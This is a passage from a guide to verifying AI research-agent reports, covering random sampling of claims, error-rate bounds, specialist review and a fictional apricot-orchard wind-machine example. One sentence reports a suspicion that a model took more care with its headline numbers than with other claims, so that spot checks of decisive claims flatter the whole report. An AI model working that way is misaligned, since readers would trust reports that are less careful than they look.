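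A specialist's time is better spent on claims that remain uncertain after the source check, such as decisive claims that depend on a study's methods and important claims on which two verifiers disagree. In the first section's roof paint example, the newcomer would send a building engineer the corrected claim, the results table and the paragraph describing the painted and unpainted flats, because the flaw is in how the trial compared the flats.

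No experiment has tested the following plan for a one-hour check. It allows more time per claim than the last rounds of DeepFact did, because the specialist won't be familiar with the report.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Three decisive or disputed claims, with their passages | 30 minutes |
| Two short known-answer claims, mixed in with the others | 10 minutes |
| Two open questions about the report's conclusion | 20 minutes |

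**It's better to get the specialist's verdict before showing the verifier's objection.** The specialists in DeepFact also first judged each claim alone. The objection can go on a separate page, without the name of the model that wrote it. The specialist can change the verdict after reading the objection.

**The newcomer can hide one altered claim and one sound one in the set the specialist checks.** Both start as claims that have passed a full source check, and the newcomer changes one detail in one of them, such as a number or a condition. Without the sound claim, a specialist who rejects everything would get a perfect score. It is fair to tell the specialist in advance that the set contains tests, as Huang and colleagues did, and to remove the altered claim from the notes afterwards.

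Two claims are too few to judge a specialist's accuracy, and the specialists in DeepFact missed between 28 and 47 percent of planted errors. But here the specialist has the relevant passage, so missing an alteration that contradicts it suggests hurried reading. If that happens, the newcomer should ask how the specialist checked the other claims.

The newcomer could ask a specialist open questions such as "Which study or topic would you expect to find here that the report leaves out?" and "Who in your field would reject this conclusion, and what evidence would they give?" The newcomer should look up any study the specialist names. DeepFact scored individual sentences, so it doesn't show how well specialists answer such questions.

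**A specialist should be free to answer "unsure."** In *Kosmos* (2025), a paper about an AI agent that carries out research, scientists marked sampled statements as supported, refuted or unsure. The researchers reviewed every "unsure" verdict and, if the statement had been unclear, clarified it and asked for a definite answer. A newcomer can also clarify a vague claim, but shouldn't press for a verdict if the specialist lacks the evidence or the background.

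It may be a good sign when a specialist says a claim is outside their area. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants predicted whether research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. Their accuracy was not related to their education, publications or experience, but the more accurate participants were more likely to say that a claim was outside their area. If a specialist says this about a decisive claim, the newcomer can ask who works on that exact question and send the claim to that person.

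## One report checked from start to finish

Suppose a retired nurse inherits a hillside apricot orchard and asks a research agent whether to buy a wind machine to protect it from spring frost. A wind machine is a tall fan. On still, clear nights, the air several meters up stays warmer than the air around the blossoms, and the fan mixes the two. The agent's report recommends buying one. The owner, the report, its sources and the results of every check below are fictional.

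The report has 120 claims with citations, which link to 60 different sources, and 40 claims without. A full check takes six hours.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| 1. Mark the decisive claims | 15 minutes |
| 2. Test all 60 links | 20 minutes |
| 3. Trace the five decisive claims | 50 minutes |
| 4. Trace 20 random claims from the other 115 and follow up any errors | 95 minutes |
| 5. Run a verifier on the most important claims and settle its flags | 90 minutes |
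| 6. Take the remaining dispute to a specialist | 90 minutes |

These times assume ten minutes for a decisive claim and four for an ordinary one. Huang and colleagues found that a single difficult claim could take hours, so it helps to set a limit, such as 15 minutes, after which you write "not verified" and move on.

### Marking the decisive claims and testing the links

Huang and colleagues rate claims by importance from 1 to 5. If a level 5 claim is removed, the report's main argument fails. A level 4 claim is key evidence for a level 5 claim, and a level 1 claim is irrelevant. Someone with a decision to make can also change a claim and see whether the decision would change.

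The orchard report concludes that the machine will pay for itself in eight years. That conclusion has no citation, but it follows from the value of the owner's normal crop, €60,000 a year, and five cited claims:

1. A damaging frost comes about one spring in three.
2. Such a frost destroys half the crop.
3. On frost nights, the air ten meters up is about 3°C warmer than the air around the blossoms.
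4. A wind machine prevents 60 percent of the loss.
5. The machine costs €40,000 to install and €1,000 a year to run.

The machine would save €60,000 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 60 percent, or €6,000 a year. After running costs, €5,000 is left, so the owner would recover the €40,000 in eight years. Claim 3 isn't part of the calculation, but the machine would be useless without warmer air above the trees.

Recalculating the payback time with different figures shows which claims matter most. The machine would take 20 years to pay for itself if any one of the figures in claims 1, 2 and 4 were half as large, but only ten years if the running costs were twice as high.

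The other 39 uncited claims are mostly definitions and general remarks. None affects the calculation, and the owner doesn't rely on any of them without finding a source.

Next, a link-checking program opens 51 of the 60 links. Six more block the program but open in a browser. The last three are dead, but the Wayback Machine has copies of two of the pages, and a title search finds the third at a new address, so all the sources exist. The owner writes down the date because, as Rao and colleagues point out, a link test shows only whether a page was available at that moment. If she had found a fabricated source, she would have marked its claims as unsourced and taken them off the list before drawing a sample.

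### Tracing the decisive claims

The owner traces each decisive claim to a passage in its source. The passages support claims 2 and 5. Claims 1 and 3 match 30 years of records from a weather station on the valley floor.

Claim 4 is wrong because of a misattributed number. In the cited trial's results, 60 percent is the figure for plots with both a wind machine and gas heaters. The figure for plots with only a wind machine is 35 percent. This changes the conclusion, because at 35 percent the machine saves €3,500 a year, or €2,500 after running costs, and takes 16 years to pay for itself.

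When a reader finds an error in a decisive claim, the first step is to recalculate the conclusion. If the new result settles the decision, the reader can stop checking. Here it doesn't, because the purchase looks poor but not absurd for a machine that should last about 20 years.

### What a random sample can show

The owner can't trace all of the other 115 claims, so she numbers them and has a spreadsheet pick 20 at random instead of choosing the ones that look suspicious. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US regulator for company audits, requires that every item have a chance of selection, because otherwise the sample may not represent the rest.

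If a share p of the claims is wrong, a random claim is sound with probability 1 − p. The chance that n random claims are all sound is therefore

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 10 percent of the report's claims are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of containing no errors, and so an 88 percent chance of containing at least one. If 5 percent are wrong, the chance of at least one error in the sample falls to 64 percent.

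The same formula shows how many errors could remain after a clean sample. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the upper limit for medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. They set the chance of a clean sample to 5 percent and solve for p:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a sample of 20 claims contains no errors, the upper limit on the share of wrong claims in the report is 13.9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If more than that share were wrong, a sample of 20 would be free of errors less than 5 percent of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of claims checked gives nearly the same limit, here 15 percent.

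These formulas assume that the checker notices every error in the sample, which is optimistic. With the full article open, participants in the CSIRO experiment, reported in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), caught about 74 percent of the wrong answers, and the specialists in DeepFact caught between 53 and 72 percent. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* gives a formula for surveys that use an imperfect test:

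chance of a flag = p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate

If the reader rechecks every flag and removes the false alarms, the remaining flags are all real errors. The reader then has to divide the upper limit by the catch rate. If a checker who catches 60 percent of errors finds none in a sample of 20 claims, up to 13.9/0.6, or about 23 percent, of the claims could still be wrong.

| Random claims checked | Chance of finding an error if 5% are wrong | If 10% are wrong | If 30% are wrong | Share that may be wrong after a clean sample | The same, if the checker catches 60% of errors |
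|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 83% | 45% | 75% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 97% | 26% | 43% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | 99.9% | 14% | 23% |
| 60 | 95% | 99.8% | nearly 100% | 5% | 8% |

A small sample of claims can expose a bad report more easily than it can show that a report is good. Five checks will usually turn up an error if 30 percent of the claims are wrong, but almost any report could pass five checks. Under a similar PCAOB benchmark, auditors who can tolerate an error rate of 5 percent may accept the result if they find no errors in 60 items, but two or more errors may be too many.

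The catch rate is the weakest number in this calculation because a newcomer has to guess it, which makes the 23 percent a guess too. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2013), an industrial standard for samples with no defects, allows a correction for a checker's mistakes only if the checker's error rate is well known.

### Sample size and the length of the report

The formulas above assume that the report contains infinitely many claims. ASTM also covers samples from a fixed number of items, for which the limit is slightly lower. If a reader checks 20 of the 115 claims and finds all 20 sound, they can be 95 percent confident that at most 14 of the 115 (12 percent) are wrong, compared with 16 by the simpler formula.

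The assurance a reader gets from checking part of a report depends mostly on how many claims they check, not what share of the report those claims make up. In *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, Gogovi (2026) recommends checking every reference that a general chatbot supplies from memory, but only a quarter of the output from tools that extract information directly from papers. A quarter of a 40-claim report is ten claims, and if all ten are sound, up to nine of the 40 (23 percent) may still be wrong. A quarter of a 400-claim report is 100 claims, and if all 100 are sound, up to 10 of the 400 (2.5 percent) may still be wrong.

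A longer report also leaves more claims unchecked if the reader spends the same amount of time on it. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) warns that a partial check of a long AI-written text gives evidence about its reliability but does not guarantee that the whole text is reliable.

Confirming a very low error rate would take too much checking. To be 95 percent sure that at most one of the 115 claims is wrong, the owner would have to check 89 of them and find no errors. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses the same calculation to look for flaws in tests of AI agents. It sets its threshold at 5 percent and describes that choice as arbitrary.

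### After the first error in the sample

The seventh claim in the owner's sample is wrong. The report gives a temperature for killing apricot blossoms, but in the source that number is for cherries. She notes the error and checks the rest of the sample, because stopping there would give her a poor estimate of the report's error rate. The fifteenth claim is also wrong, and the other 18 are correct.

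Two errors in 20 suggest that about 10 percent of the claims are wrong, but the true rate could be much higher or lower. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards institute, explains how to calculate the range exactly. In its example, four items in a sample of 20 are defective, and the 90 percent confidence interval for the defect rate runs from 7 to 40 percent. The table applies the same method to smaller numbers of errors.

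| Errors in 20 random claims | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.3–22% |
| 2 | 10% | 2–28% |
| 4 | 20% | 7–40% |

The upper end of each interval is a limit at 95 percent confidence, like the 14 percent for a clean sample.

The causes of errors matter as well as their number. The PCAOB tells auditors to ask whether an error came from carelessness, a misunderstanding or fraud, and whether it affects other parts of the audit. Both errors the owner found are in claims attributed to the same growers' handbook, which the report cites nine times. She checks the other seven claims, which takes 15 minutes because she already has the handbook open, and finds one more error.

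If the first few random claims had nearly all been wrong, she could have stopped sampling and ordered a new report. Three errors in a sample of five would make it very unlikely that fewer than 19 percent of the report's claims were wrong.

If the source for a sampled claim won't open, the owner shouldn't replace the claim with one that is easier to check, because the agent may also have read the hard-to-open sources least carefully. The owner should instead calculate the result twice, once counting the claim as sound and once counting it as wrong. If both results lead to the same decision, the owner doesn't need the source to decide.

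### Why random and decisive claims need separate counts

By now the owner has found one error in five decisive claims, two in 20 random ones and one in the seven extra claims from the handbook. Only the 20 random claims represent the rest of the report, because she chose the five for their importance and the seven because she already suspected their source. Adding the counts together to get "four errors in 32" would therefore be a mistake.

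A combined rate could be too high or too low. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspected that Claude Opus 5.5 took more care with its main numbers than with the rest. If an agent does this, including the decisive claims in the rate would make the whole report look better than it is. Including the suspicious claims would make it look worse.

Auditors handle this by examining the most important items in full and leaving them out of the sample. They project the sample's error rate onto the items they sampled from, then add the errors they found in the important ones. In the orchard report, 2 of the 20 sampled claims were wrong, which projects to 11.5 of the 115 claims sampled from. Adding the error in claim 4 gives about 12 or 13 wrong claims out of 120. The 11.5 already includes the extra error from the handbook, so the owner corrects that error but doesn't add it to the total.

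The count for the decisive claims shows whether the conclusion holds, while the count for the random ones shows how carefully the agent worked. Even 20 correct claims about apricot varieties would not make up for the wrong figure in claim 4.

Neither count measures omissions. The PCAOB notes that auditors can't find missing entries by sampling the recorded ones. They have to start from another list, such as shipping documents. For a research report, that list can be the headings of a review article or a specialist's list of what is missing.

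### The verifier and the specialist

The owner now gives a verifier the five decisive claims and the 25 most important claims that she hasn't checked, with the text of each source. She runs the decisive claims three times and the others once. The cost is small. Masimov and colleagues spent $51.82 on their entire cardiology study. At $1.16 per claim, DeepFact-Eval would cost about $35 for 30 claims. Most of her 90 minutes is taken up by copying text and opening the sources for flagged claims.

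The verifier flags six claims. The sources show that three of the flags are correct and two are false alarms. The three errors are minor and count toward the 11.5 errors estimated from the sample. By that estimate, five or six wrong claims outside the five decisive ones remain undiscovered, probably mostly among the 63 claims that neither the owner nor the verifier has checked.

The sixth flag, on claim 3, is that the weather station is on the valley floor while the orchard is on a slope. The source confirms the station's location, but the owner can't tell whether the difference matters. She writes a one-page question for a frost adviser, who charges €150 an hour.

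The adviser says that cold air flows downhill and collects on the valley floor. The station therefore probably records more frosts than the orchard has, and the layer of warm air may be at a different height over the slope. This weakens claims 1 and 3. If damaging frosts reach the orchard only one spring in five, the machine would save €2,100 a year, or €1,100 after running costs, and would take 36 years to pay for itself. The adviser suggests hanging thermometers at two heights in the orchard for one spring before buying anything. When asked what the report leaves out, the adviser mentions noise, since the machine would run at night near other houses.

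### How errors combine in a conclusion

A conclusion that needs several claims is less certain than any one of them. If each of five independent claims is 90 percent likely to be right, all five are right with probability

0.9⁵ = 59 percent

Checking helps a lot. Suppose the owner traces a claim and would notice an error 75 percent of the time. If the claim passes, the chance that it is wrong falls from 10 percent to

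(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.25) = 2.7 percent

If all five claims pass such a check, the probability that the conclusion holds is 87 percent. If they also pass a second, equally good check whose errors are independent of the first's, the probability is 97 percent. Making one claim certain and leaving the other four at 90 percent raises the conclusion's probability only from 59 to 66 percent, so it is better to check all the decisive claims once before checking any of them twice.

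The five claims may not be independent. Claims 1 and 3 in the orchard report both rely on the valley station, so a problem with it affects both. The chance that all five claims are right ranges from 50 percent, if no two errors ever occur together, to 90 percent, if errors always occur together. When claims share a source, it is worth checking what they have in common, which here was the station's location.

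The calculation also assumes that any error overturns the conclusion. A small error in the running cost would not, so 59 percent is too pessimistic for an argument that holds despite some mistakes. But the calculation leaves out the chance that the report has missed something important, such as the noise.

### With 15 minutes, two hours or a day

| Time | What to do | What the result is good for |
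|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Mark the decisive claims (5 minutes) and trace the one most likely to change the decision (10 minutes) | Getting oriented, or quoting the one claim that passed |
| Two hours | Mark the decisive claims (15), trace all five (50), trace ten random claims (40), then recalculate and follow up errors (15) | Quoting any claim that passed, or rejecting a conclusion that has failed |
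| A day | All six steps | A costly decision, provided that no decisive claim is still in dispute |

If the owner has only 15 minutes, she should start with claim 4. Claims 1 and 2 affect the result just as much, but claim 4 depends on one trial, and the agent could easily have confused one treatment with another. Starting there, she would have found the error without testing any links.

The two-hour plan leaves out the separate link test because tracing a claim already involves opening its link. Even if all ten randomly chosen claims check out, that result would still be consistent with an error rate of 26 percent, so this sample is mainly useful for catching a very bad report.

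The steps are ordered by how much work they take. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checking as a process in which early effort catches obvious errors, while further effort requires recalculation, outside sources or an expert. In one of the paper's example formulas, going from half effort to full effort is 1.4 times as demanding as reaching half effort.

### When to stop checking

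The reader should keep checking while the expected loss that a check would avoid is greater than the cost of the check. For a single claim,

value of a check = chance the claim is wrong × chance the check catches it × loss avoided

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests AI reviewers on a task where checking is barely worthwhile. Each reviewer receives a short financial brief with nine figures, one of which may be wrong. A full check takes 27 minutes. When 5 percent of briefs contain an error, skipping the check loses an expected 30 minutes, which implies that each undetected error loses 600 minutes. If a full check finds every error, it saves time on average once more than 4.5 percent of briefs contain one. At 5 percent, 54 percent of the AI reviewers checked every line.

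The orchard report has at least three possible uses. The table is based on these assumptions: each claim has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a check catches 75 percent of errors, and ten minutes of the owner's time is worth €5. The losses are guesses, but even rough guesses are enough to tell the three cases apart.

| Use | Loss if the claim is wrong | Value of the first check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
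| Getting oriented before talking to other growers | €20 | €1.50 | €5 |
| Quoting the 60 percent figure in a grant application | €500 | €37.50 | €5 |
| Buying the machine | €20,000, if she can resell it for half the price | €1,500 | €5 |

If the owner is reading the report to get oriented, checking individual claims isn't worth the time. She can use it to learn what a wind machine does and which questions to ask, as long as she doesn't repeat its figures as facts. The other growers will probably correct some of the mistakes.

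If the newcomer wants to quote the figure, the first check is clearly worthwhile, and here it would show that the right figure is 35 percent. If the figure had passed, the chance of an error would have fallen to 2.7 percent, and a second, independent check would have been worth about €10. A third would have been worth €2.60, so she should have stopped at two. Rereading the same page doesn't count as an independent check, but a verifier's objection might. Checking a random sample of claims doesn't help here, because this figure could be wrong even if 20 others were sound.

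When the decision is costly, a third check would still be worth about €100 for each decisive claim, even after two successful ones. The owner will probably run out of independent checks before they stop being worth the money. Consulting the specialist is also worthwhile. If the owner thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the valley records are misleading, and the specialist would notice this 75 percent of the time, the advice is worth up to €6,000. It costs €195, including the owner's time.

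A check has no value if its result can't change what the reader does. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave AI models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a partner before relying on it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of them, and in 17 the available tests wouldn't have reduced later costs at all. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it. The owner would make the same mistake if she spent an hour confirming the exact running cost after learning that the machine might take 36 years to pay for itself.

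A single check can be useless when the stakes are very low or very high. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives the limits for an AI agent that must decide whether to act on stored information. Suppose a claim is 10 percent likely to be wrong, a check gives the right verdict 90 percent of the time, and not acting costs €2,000. If acting on a wrong claim would lose less than €4,000, acting is better even if the claim fails the check. If it would lose more than €164,000, not acting is better even if the claim passes. Between those limits, a check can change the decision. Above the upper limit, the reader needs several independent checks or a much more reliable one.

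People tend to break this rule when checking is hard. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that people rely on AI more when its output is hard to check, and that they overestimate what language models know. But a hard-to-open source doesn't make a claim more likely to be right. Estimating the loss and setting a time budget before reading the report make this mistake less likely.

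### Testing a system on a familiar subject

The 10 percent error rate in these calculations came from the sample. A reader who already knows how a research agent tends to perform can start with a better estimate. One way to get that estimate is to request a report on a subject the reader knows well.

The owner could ask the same agent for a report on preventing pressure sores, a subject she knows from nursing. Before reading it, she should write down five points that any good report would include, because the list will make omissions easier to notice. Then she can mark the claims that seem wrong, outdated or overstated. This test can expose errors she couldn't have recognized in a report about frost.

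She should still check a random sample against the sources. Even the specialists in DeepFact missed many errors in their own subjects, so when someone who knows the field notices nothing wrong in a report, that is only weak evidence that it has no errors.

A good result may not carry over to another field, for several reasons:

- **The sources differ.** Nursing has free national guidelines and many review articles. Information about frost in one valley may exist only in station records and a growers' handbook.
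- **The task differs.** A report that summarizes guidelines doesn't show how well the agent combines figures from several sources into a calculation.
- **The length differs.** Sources supported fewer of the claims when Onweller and colleagues let models search more, so a short test report may give too favorable a picture of a long one.
- **The system changes.** Vendors replace the underlying models, and newer ones don't always cite more accurately.

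A bad result is more useful than a good one. If the agent takes numbers from the wrong rows of nursing tables, the owner has good reason to look for the same error in the frost report.

A reader can also learn a system's track record by logging every randomly chosen claim they check, with the date, the agent, the subject, the type of error and the length of the report. Over time, the log gives a larger sample than any single report. However, claims from the same report tend to be right or wrong together, so Huang and colleagues treated whole reports, not individual claims, as the independent units in their statistical tests. This grouping matters when using the log to predict how accurate the next report will be, but not when estimating one report's error rate from a random sample of its claims.

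The formula for independent judges gives a rough correction. Suppose the log contains 20 claims from each of three reports, all sound, and the correlation between claims in the same report is 0.1. Each set of 20 then counts as about 7 independent claims, and all 60 count as about 21. The upper limit on the agent's error rate rises from 5 percent to 13. If the 60 claims came from six reports, ten from each, they would count as about 32 independent claims, and the limit would be 9 percent. Checking a few claims in every report, across several subjects, is therefore better than checking many in one.
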